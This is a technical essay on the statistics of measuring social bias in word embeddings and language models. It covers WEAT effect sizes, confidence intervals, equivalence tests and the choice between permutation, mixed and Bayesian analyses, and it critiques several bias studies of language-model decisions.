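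Cabello and colleagues imagine four groups, from the north, east, south and west. Each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word. Southerners, for example, say "northern" when they complain. A program that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral learns that "northern" is negative. Removing this association does nothing for northerners, who never use the word, and makes the program worse at recognizing complaints from southerners, because "northern" makes up a quarter of the words they use. Cabello and colleagues mention a real parallel on Chinese social media, where the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user is a young woman.

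Cabello and colleagues compared three bias scores, two of them versions of WEAT, with two fairness measures in 13 BERT-style models. The fairness measures showed how much better a model's guesses for a missing word matched men's guesses than women's. The researchers conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but they report only the signs of the correlations.

The six correlations can be calculated from the published tables. Five lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between one version of WEAT and the measure that gives partial credit for near misses, is 0.61, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.87. One such result among six could be chance. But with 13 models, even a correlation of exactly zero would have an interval from −0.55 to 0.55. The data are therefore too few to show that bias and fairness are independent, although the thought experiment proves that they can be.

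### Links in larger language models

Studies of larger models have found stronger links, mostly when both measurements come from the model's answers or word probabilities. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four models on WinoBias. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose the occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They calculated this from both the model's next-word probabilities and its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 in every model. For other kinds of bias in a question-answering test, the lowest correlations ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

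These results show that a preference can persist when the prompt changes. They provide little evidence about cosine similarities, since both measurements record which occupation the model prefers in the same sentences. The size of the bias can also change even when the correlation is high. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22 to 10 percentage points when the researchers used a multiple-choice prompt without examples.

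Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, intervened on three models instead of measuring a correlation. They trained the models to give more equal probabilities to answers such as "women" and "men" when asked who has difficulty repaying loans, then used them in classification tasks based on credit, employment and income data. The decisions became fairer in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than a correlation that a model's stereotypes affect its decisions, although retraining may have changed more than the stereotypes.

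The most direct test of whether a model's associations carry over into its decisions found almost no connection. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. Eight models gave 8,256 answers. In one part, a model was given a surname and had to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige or types of secondary school. In another, it scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, where the same evidence appeared under either an elite or a common surname.

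| Model | Association, elite minus common (points) | Decision score, elite minus common | 95% interval for decisions | Decision gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | −0.349 to 0.323 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | −0.375 to 0.526 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.656 to 0.443 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −4.057 to 1.120 | −0.049 |
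| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | −0.891 to 1.927 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.057 to 0.005 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.010 to 0.286 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −6.901 to 4.443 | −0.034 |

Across eight models, the correlation between the association and decision gaps is 0.20 (p = 0.63), with a 95% interval from about −0.59 to 0.79. This result alone rules out very little, as Abdullah X acknowledges. Across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, the correlation is 0.065.

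The decision gaps are stronger evidence. Abdullah X set a margin of 0.10 standard deviations in advance and tested whether each gap was reliably smaller than that, which a non-significant difference alone could not show. The gap was reliably smaller for five models, including the three with the largest association gaps apart from GPT-5.4 Mini.

However, the same margin equals a different number of raw points for each model. Dividing each gap by its standardized value gives a standard deviation of about 28 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 1.5 for Llama 4 Maverick, which used a very different scoring scale. The margin is therefore about 2.8 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.15 for Llama. Llama's gap is the only one whose interval excludes zero, but in raw points it is about a ninth the size of GPT-5.4 Mini's.

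The tasks were artificial, and the prompts supplied clear evidence about each candidate. Surnames might matter more when there is little evidence. Abdullah X had planned to repeat some runs and to test the models in English, but cancelled both because spending had reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75.

### What a significant WEAT result supports

A significant WEAT result supports the narrow claim that the tested vectors contain the association for the chosen words. For GloVe or word2vec, it is also evidence about the text the vectors were trained on, though word frequency and word choice can distort the result.

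An embedding bias score does not support the claim that a chatbot treats women, Muslims or applicants with African-American names unfairly. The vectors often come from a different model. Even when they come from the chatbot itself, its answers also depend on later layers, further training and the prompt. To claim unfair treatment, a researcher has to observe how the chatbot treats people, for example by changing only the name in otherwise identical applications.

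### Thirty answers to one emergency call

Testing models' answers directly brings back the problem of what counts as one observation. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked how urgently police should respond. They used 15 pairs of transcripts, in English and Mandarin Chinese, and the two versions of a call differed in one detail, such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man.

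Each data point is one answer, converted to a number from 1 (no police response) to 5 (immediate specialized response). Each model gave 30 answers to each version in each language, 19,800 in total. The 30 prompts contained the same transcript with ten different pairs of opening and closing phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", each used three times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero.

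For each model, call and language, Guey and colleagues used a t-test to compare two sets of 30 answers, then divided the difference in means by the pooled standard deviation to get Cohen's d. The last column below is calculated from the published gaps and effect sizes.

| Model and language | Call and detail changed | Gap in levels | d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5, English | followed home, gender | 0.933 | 5.20 | 0.18 |
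| DeepSeek V3.2, Chinese | followed home, gender | 1.467 | 2.22 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2, English | followed home, race | −0.500 | −1.31 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax M2.5, English | followed home, race | −0.533 | −0.76 | 0.70 |

DeepSeek's gap is more than 1.5 times Ernie's, but its d is less than half of Ernie's. GPT-5.2 and MiniMax have nearly the same gap, yet one d is well above Cohen's threshold for "large" and the other is below it. The effect size depends mostly on how uniform a model's answers are.

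Ernie's figures exactly match a case in which all 30 answers to one version are the same and 28 of the 30 answers to the other are one level higher. The gap is then 28/30 = 0.933. The standard deviations are 0 and 0.254, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.179 and d is 5.20. If all 30 answers to the second version had been one level higher, the pooled standard deviation would have been zero and d undefined.

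An invented example shows that d can be large even when the gap is small. A chatbot suggests a salary for the same CV under two names, 30 times each. Under one name it always suggests $70,000. Under the other it suggests $70,100 in 28 runs and $70,000 in two. The gap is $93, or 0.13 percent of the salary, and d is again 5.20. If rewording the CV produced suggestions with a standard deviation of $2,000, the same gap would be only about 0.05 standard deviations. Unlike WEAT's d, this version has no upper limit.

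The gaps in the dispatch study are not trivial, since a difference of one level can decide whether officers leave immediately. Guey and colleagues also base their main comparisons on gaps in levels, which are easier to interpret than d.

Repeated prompts also affect the p-values. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the three repeats would add no information, and each version would have ten observations instead of 30. For a d of 0.6, a t-test gives p = 0.02 with 30 answers per version and about 0.20 with ten. The models were apparently not that consistent, because deviating answers would then have come in multiples of three, and there were two. But the repeats are still far from independent. The t-test also ignores the pairing between the two versions, which used the same phrases in each run.

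More runs would not make up for having only one transcript, just as more emails could not make up for having only ten names. To generalize to calls about someone being followed, researchers would need many such calls, each worded differently.

In the study, gaps were larger when the right priority was unclear, and this pattern extends over several calls. The average absolute gap was 0.207 levels in the nine calls with an unclear priority, compared with 0.015 in the six calls about violence in progress. All 34 gaps of at least half a level came from those nine calls. The published p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ was calculated as if the 330 combinations of model, call and language were independent, although they come from only 15 calls.

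### Judging one person or choosing between two

The format of a question can change the result as much as the choice of model does. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converts several bias benchmarks into two formats. In the isolated format, a model might read that a school needs a math teacher and say whether the school should hire Mary. In the comparative format, the model has to choose between Mary and James. Both formats leave out the information that would justify an answer.

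The study measured bias as a difference between two proportions, which runs from −1 to 1. It generated 25 answers per prompt. On a benchmark that offers people some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a gender gap of about 0.00 in the isolated format and 0.77 in the comparative one. A gap of 0.77 means the model chose the woman in about 88 percent of the pairs. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer, the formats no longer differed significantly.

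Marcuzzi and colleagues interpret such results as hidden discrimination that comparison reveals. That may be right, but a forced choice measures how consistent a preference is, and a very weak preference can be perfectly consistent. A model that rated every woman 80.1 and every man 80.0 might approve both when evaluating them separately, but choose the woman every time in a direct comparison. The gap would go from 0 to 1 without any change in the ratings.

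A weak preference can have large effects if a company uses the model to break ties. Among 1,000 pairs of equally qualified candidates, a gap of 0.77 would give women about 885 of the jobs. This supports the advice of Marcuzzi and colleagues that researchers should use comparisons to look for bias and companies should avoid them in ambiguous cases where possible.

The best-known association test for chat models, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2025, also relies on forced choices. A model receives words such as "home", "career" and "science" and assigns each to one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, as Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) describe in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*. Bai and colleagues found that such tests predict biased decisions better than embedding scores do, and that models showed more bias in relative decisions than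 in absolute ones. They also warned against comparing their test's scores with human results on the Implicit Association Test. Marcuzzi and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues dismissed direct questions about bias too soon, because they had tried them only in isolation or with a neutral answer available.

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, stay closer to the human test and analyse each answer separately. Each trial gives a model one word, such as a career word, and the model must choose which pair of categories the word belongs to. In half the trials the pairs fit the stereotype (male with career, female with family), and in the other half they are reversed. If the model makes more mistakes with the reversed pairs, the stereotype may be interfering with the task.

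They tested three models on 960 trials in total, with 80 different words in each combination of model, topic and pairing. Their Bayesian model estimates refusals separately from mistakes and has a term for each word, so a few difficult words cannot dominate the result. It reports the difference in the probability of a correct answer:

| Model | Topic | Difference | 95% posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|
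| Claude Sonnet 4 | career and family | 0.086 | 0.026 to 0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | science and arts | 0.020 | 0.003 to 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | career and family | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.049 |
| GPT-5 | career and family | 0.004 | −0.003 to 0.017 |

Gemini's interval barely excludes zero. A difference of 0.017 is between one and two answers in 80. Readers can see that the estimate is small because it is in units of probability, whereas a d based on near-identical answers would have hidden this.

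This design gets more information from each answer than the dispatch study does because the words differ. It still assumes that reversing the pairs has the same effect on the log-odds for every word. If the effect varies between words, the intervals are probably too narrow. All the trials also use one basic prompt, so the intervals leave out the effect of wording the task differently.

### How many test sentences are enough?

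*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) calculates that more than 11,903 data points are needed to claim bias in a hypothetical coreference program that is 5 percentage points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on others. That is about 3.8 times the size of WinoBias. With WinoBias, the gap would have to be at least 9.75 points to support a claim of bias. If such claims need this much data, most tests of program bias are far too small.

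By Bernstein's inequality, the required number of sentences n is

n > [2σ² + 2Cδ/(3γ)] × ln[2/(1 − ρ)] / δ²

Here δ is the observed gap (0.05), ρ the confidence level (0.95), C the cost of one error (1) and γ the share of the smaller group of sentences (0.5). The variance of a single sentence's contribution to the gap is σ², which Ethayarajh set to its maximum of 4. This gives

n > (8 + 0.067) × 3.689 / 0.0025 ≈ 11,903

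The assumed variance makes the result very conservative. A sentence contributes 0 if the program gets it right, and 2 or −2, depending on the group, if the program gets it wrong. The variance can be 4 only if the program gets every sentence wrong, but then its accuracy would be zero for both groups and there would be no gap.

With an average error rate of 10 percent, σ² is about 0.40 and the same formula requires only about 1,270 sentences. An ordinary comparison of two proportions, using the normal approximation, would require about 550. Ethayarajh's own check also suggests that the intervals are wide. In data with a known difference, the 95% intervals contained it every time, even with samples of 100, although a 95% interval can miss up to one time in 20.

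When Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a few examples in the prompt, it resolved 99.6 percent of the stereotypical sentences correctly and 94.1 percent of the others. At these error rates, the formula requires only about 390 sentences for the gap of 5.5 points. WinoBias has 1,580 sentences of the unambiguous kind they tested.

The figure of 11,903 that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak cite when they discuss short word lists refers to data points, which Ethayarajh's summary on a Stanford website describes as examples that a researcher gives to a program. It is not a recommended length for word lists. A WEAT with eight names per set does not need 11,903 names, and the formula does not apply to its effect size.

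The calculation is too optimistic because it treats the sentences as independent, although the 3,160 sentences in WinoBias share only 40 occupations. A program that has trouble with female mechanics may fail on many sentences about mechanics for the same reason. Adding thousands more sentences about the same 40 occupations would make the estimate for those occupations more precise but reveal little about others.

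## What a study of embedding bias should report

Researchers tend to report what their software prints, and the common tools print little about uncertainty. The Python library WEFE returns WEAT's test statistic as its main result, along with the effect size d. The p-value appears as "nan" ("not a number") unless the user requests a permutation test, which is one-sided by default. The R package sweater prints less. Its output for the math-and-arts example on GESIS Methods Hub's *sweater* page is an effect size of 1.055015 and the names of two functions, one of which runs the significance test.

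| | WEFE | sweater |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by default | test statistic and d | d |
| p-value | on request | separate function |
| Raw difference | statistic divided by list length | on request |
| Confidence interval for WEAT | none | none |

The six decimals suggest far more precision than the test has. With eight words per set, the 95% interval for this d runs from about 0.15 to 1.5. The package's manual, Chan's *Speedy Word Embedding Association Test and Extras Using R*, says d can be read like Cohen's d. WEFE's manual describes d as independent of the number of words in each set. That is true of its scale, but short lists produce large values by chance far more often than long ones, and neither manual warns about this.

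### The claim and the words

A report should start with its claim and name the source of uncertainty that matters for it, whether that is the choice of words, the text, the training run or, in contextual models, the sentences around the words. The author checklist printed with *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) requires authors to state which sources of variability their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno and colleagues list the sources their intervals leave out, such as the choice of documents and the model's settings.

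A study should report the number of independent units alongside the number of data points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for tests of language models in which several questions share one passage of text. On one reading test, the standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated all questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the same principle to planning evaluations. A study that uses a WEAT with 256 word pairs should therefore state that the pairs come from 16 target words and 16 attribute words.

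Readers also need the exact word lists the program used. By default, WEFE drops words that the embedding doesn't contain, up to 20 percent of each set, without warning the user or showing the loss in its output. A set of eight names can lose one this way.

### The difference and its interval

*Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) describes effect sizes with confidence intervals as a minimum requirement for reporting, in line with the American Psychological Association's guidelines. For WEAT, the raw difference should come first, together with the four mean similarities behind it. *ML-EAT* gives these means for the 2017 tests on GloVe, and they show how differently a "large" effect can arise:

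| Test | X with A | X with B | Y with A | Y with B | Raw difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| Math, arts; male, female | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Young, old people's names; pleasant, unpleasant | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

Insects lie closer to unpleasant words, but old people's names lie closer to *pleasant* words, only by less than young people's names do. In the math-and-arts test, each set of target words is almost equally close to male and female words. (Rounding could change each raw difference by up to 0.02.)

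*ML-EAT* then sorts such results into nine patterns, according to whether each target set has a significant association of its own. The means are more useful than the patterns, because the patterns again depend on a significance threshold. In the larger test of racial names, European-American names had an effect size of 0.46 towards pleasant words, which counted as no association, although with 25 attribute words per set an effect size of about 0.47 would have been significant.

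When word lists are short, the method used to calculate the confidence interval matters. Miller recommends the usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in most cases. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 right-or-wrong questions and found that both the formula and the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

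These figures are for right-or-wrong answers, so they don't carry over exactly to cosine similarities, but the direction does. With eight words per set, a simple bootstrap interval is about 15 percent narrower than one from the t distribution. If the scores are normally distributed, the bootstrap interval contains the true difference about 91 percent of the time instead of 95. For lists this short, a t interval or one obtained by inverting the permutation test is a better default.

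The effect size needs an interval too, and a statement of which standard deviation it uses. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives a common formula for the standard error of Cohen's d with groups of n₁ and n₀:

SE = √[(n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀))]

The standard error formula is for the textbook d. Applying it directly to a WEAT effect size of 1.27 with eight words per set gives an interval from 0.20 to 2.34, which extends past WEAT's maximum of 2. The textbook d for the same data is 1.54, with a standard error of 0.57 and an interval from 0.42 to 2.65. Dividing each limit by √(1 + limit²/4) converts it back to WEAT's scale, giving an interval from about 0.4 to 1.6.

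### Plots, control words and repeated training

A plot of the association scores, with one dot per target word, shows whether a large d comes from two groups that are far apart or from two tight clusters that are only slightly apart. A short WEAT needs only 16 dots. Sweater's plotting function doesn't support WEAT results, but the package's WEAT output includes every word's score, so users can draw the plot themselves.

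The plot should include control words on the same axis. Without them, readers can't tell whether a group is unusually close to a stereotype or whether all words for people are that close, as happened with gender and occupations on Reddit.

Recomputing the results with each word left out in turn takes little computation and shows how much they depend on any single word. If one name scores 0.2 higher than the other seven in its set, it raises the set's mean by 0.025, which is half the raw difference in the simulated example. The report should give the range of results and name the words whose removal changes them most. The same check works for attribute words.

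A study has to retrain with several seeds to measure how much its result depends on the training run, and resample documents to measure how much it depends on the text. The number of resamples affects the resulting interval. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) builds a 90% interval by training embeddings on 20 resampled corpora and taking the second smallest and second largest results as limits. On average, those limits enclose only 17/21 of the distribution, or 81 percent. The smallest and largest results would enclose 19/21, or 90 percent. The paper's proposed 95% interval from 40 resamples has the same flaw and covers about 90 percent.

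Tests of a chatbot's answers can repeat each question instead of repeating the training, but the same limit applies. In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking six times reduces it by five ninths. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In a true-or-false example, setting it to zero triples the part of the variance that repeats can't remove.

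### How many tests

In its 2016 statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association asked researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and which analyses they ran. The number of tests matters because ten independent tests with no real effects have a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. In a bias study, the count includes tests on word lists and embeddings that the researchers tried and dropped.

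The choice of correction for multiple tests can change which results are significant. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests of 2017 would need a p-value below 0.005. Six pass, and the four with p-values between 0.007 and 0.017 fail. Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive just as strictly, but it relaxes the threshold at each step, comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. All ten tests pass under Holm's method. Since it never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, there is little reason to use Bonferroni.

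Correcting for multiple comparisons sometimes makes little difference. Marcuzzi and colleagues compared the isolated and comparative formats for gender across ten models and five benchmarks, and 47 of the 50 differences were significant, when chance alone would produce two or three.

Claims about rankings and trends need their own tests. Vallebueno and colleagues estimated anti-Asian bias for each decade of the twentieth century and found no significant trend.

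In their paper on *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything together. Partial pooling makes false discoveries less likely by pulling extreme results towards the average, but only across results that share a model. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak fitted a separate model to each word list and embedding, so their estimates for religion had no effect on those for race.

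### Showing that a bias is negligible

A study with too few words can miss a bias of any size. But *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023), which presents a debiasing method, treats a p-value closer to 0.5 as a sign that less of the stereotype remains. In a one-sided test, a p-value of 0.5 only means that d is close to zero, so it gives the same information as the effect size. With eight words per set, even a d of exactly zero has a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 0.9, which includes "large" biases in both directions.

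To support a claim of no meaningful bias, researchers can use an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, they choose the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin. They then test whether the true difference is reliably below the margin and reliably above its negative. This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between the two. (The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5 percent error.)

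*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), an evaluation of the language model Gemma 4, used this method with 13 word pairs and a margin of 0.15. The test failed to show equivalence in all ten conditions. Such a failure doesn't prove that an effect exists, because a wide interval can cause it even when there is no effect.

The next table shows how long the word lists would have to be for an equivalence test on WEAT scores. The margin is measured in within-set standard deviations, and the last column assumes that the true difference is zero.

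| Margin | Words per set if the observed difference is exactly zero | Words per set for an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 137 | 430 |

A WEAT with eight words per set can't rule out even a "large" effect, whatever the result. Showing that an embedding is unbiased requires much longer word lists than detecting a strong bias.

A Bayesian analysis can more directly answer whether a difference is negligible. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, calculate the posterior probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent in accuracy. For a bias score, this would be the share of the posterior inside the equivalence margin. If the estimated difference is 0.005 and the margin is 0.02, the probability is 93 percent when the posterior has a standard deviation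 of 0.01, but only 49 percent when it is 0.03. Luettgau and colleagues suggest inferring equivalence when two posterior intervals overlap fully. This rule is unsafe because intervals from very little data are wide and overlap easily.

### Testing a debiasing method

In the earlier debiasing example, d fell from 1.2 to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant. The new 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, so it includes both zero and the original 1.2. The loss of significance therefore does not show that the bias has disappeared or even shrunk.

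Comparing each word's score before and after debiasing is much more sensitive, because the same words appear both times. Miller gives the standard error for such paired comparisons:

SE of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

If the raw difference has a standard error of 0.02 in both measurements and the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the change is 0.009. Ignoring the pairing would give 0.028. A drop from 0.05 to 0.02 is therefore 3.4 standard errors when the pairing is taken into account and 1.1 when it is ignored.

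*Don't Pass@k* (2025) advises researchers to declare a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. Researchers following that rule would miss this change, because the separate intervals, 0.01 to 0.09 and −0.02 to 0.06, overlap. Even a clear drop would show only that debiasing had an effect, and the researchers would still need the equivalence test to claim that the remaining bias is negligible.

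### A margin in cosine units

The hard part of an equivalence test is the margin, since cosine similarity has no agreed thresholds and its scale differs between models.

A researcher could set the smallest difference that matters by comparison with a harmless association. In GloVe, the difference for flowers and insects is about 0.09, and a fifth of this is 0.018. The math-and-arts difference of about 0.02 would then be almost exactly at the threshold, despite an effect size above 1. But nothing in the data justifies choosing a fifth over a tenth or a half.

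Random word lists from the same embedding are less suitable for setting the margin than for judging whether a result could be due to chance. The typical difference between two random lists halves when the lists become four times as long, so a margin based on them would depend on list length, even though how much a bias matters does not.

A margin is most convincing when it is based on the practical consequences of a difference in association. Suppose the crude program that rates film reviews by how pleasant their words are averages the association scores of all words. If a 300-word review mentions an actor six times, a difference of 0.05 between names shifts the average by 6 × 0.05/300, or 0.001. The researcher can compare this shift with the typical gap between good and bad reviews. However, few programs use cosines so simply. The coreference programs that Katô and Miyao tested remained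 biased even when the WEAT score was zero, so no margin in cosine units would guarantee fair results for those programs.

A report should therefore state its margin, explain it, and give the interval so that readers who prefer another margin can apply it.

### Permutation tests, mixed models and Bayesian models

Researchers who agree on all of this may still disagree about which analysis to use. The most conservative proposal keeps the permutation test and adds intervals, much as Marcuzzi and colleagues do with a randomization test and bootstrap intervals. Others would use a mixed model with terms for both target and attribute words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak prefer hierarchical Bayesian models.

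The simulated example shows where the results diverge. The table uses the example's raw difference of 0.049 and the earlier assumption of a standard deviation of 0.05 between attribute words. The priors are bell curves centred on a difference of zero.

| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target words only | 0.049 | 0.015 to 0.083 |
| Mixed model, both kinds of word | 0.049 | −0.009 to 0.107 |
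| Bayesian, both kinds of word, wide prior (standard deviation 0.3) | 0.049 | −0.009 to 0.106 |
| Bayesian, both kinds of word, sceptical prior (standard deviation 0.03) | 0.025 | −0.017 to 0.066 |

Including the attribute words in the model changes the conclusion, but switching from a mixed model to a Bayesian one with a wide prior changes almost nothing. The Bayesian result changes only when the prior is about as narrow as the standard error. If attribute words hardly differed from each other, the first three rows would agree.

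Each approach is the best choice in some setting. The permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate whatever the distribution of the scores, which helps with short lists, but its conclusion applies only to the attribute words in the test. A mixed model supports broader claims, about pleasantness in general instead of eight pleasant words. But with so few words, it may estimate the variation between attribute words as zero and return an interval that is too narrow. A Bayesian model averages over a range of plausible values for that variation instead of using a single estimate. It also gives better estimates for individual words, such as "muslim" or "priest", when each has little data.

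Bayesian methods require additional choices. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), which offers statistical advice to language researchers, tells users of these methods to state and justify their model and priors. Luettgau and colleagues list the freedom to choose priors as a drawback of their own framework. Their claim that t-tests do not quantify the uncertainty of estimates is less fair, since a t-test comes with a confidence interval, as the first row of the table shows.

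Guidance for model evaluation is moving towards a compromise between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. Bowyer and colleagues found that simple non-Bayesian intervals perform as well as Bayesian ones for a single model with independent questions, and they recommend Bayesian methods mainly for more complex data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software evalstats, chooses a non-Bayesian framework but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends leans Bayesian. It describes reporting no uncertainty at all as a far greater risk. For WEAT, a sensible default is to report the permutation test with an interval for claims about the listed attribute words, and to use a model that includes both target and attribute words for broader claims.

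### The same result, reported in full

A typical paper would describe the simulated sample in one sentence: "The X words were significantly more associated with A than the Y words were (d = 1.27, p = 0.01)." A fuller report of the same numbers might read as follows, with an invented margin of 0.03:

> The test compared eight X words with eight Y words on two sets of eight attribute words (see appendix for all lists). The X words were closer to set A, relative to set B, than the Y words were, by 0.049 in cosine similarity (95% t interval over target words: 0.015 to 0.083). About two thirds of this difference came from set A. For comparison, similarities between single pairs of neutral words have a standard deviation of about 0.08. The effect size was d = 1.27 (using the population standard deviation of all 16 scores; 95% interval 0.4 to 1.6). A two-sided permutation test over all 12,870 divisions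 of the target words gave p = 0.01. The intervals and p-value account for the choice of target words, but not for the choice of attribute words, training text or training run. The interval for the cosine difference includes values above and below 0.03, the smallest difference that would matter in this application, so we cannot tell whether the association is large enough to matter.

A study of a real embedding would add a plot, control words and the results of retraining, which a simulation with random numbers can't supply.

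This version would suit a study that had fixed its word lists in advance and run a single test. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak openly picked their example because it was unusual, so a report of it needs one more sentence: "The authors selected this division from 12,870, of which about 140 gave a statistic at least as extreme." Without that sentence, readers couldn't tell from the report that the result is due to chance.
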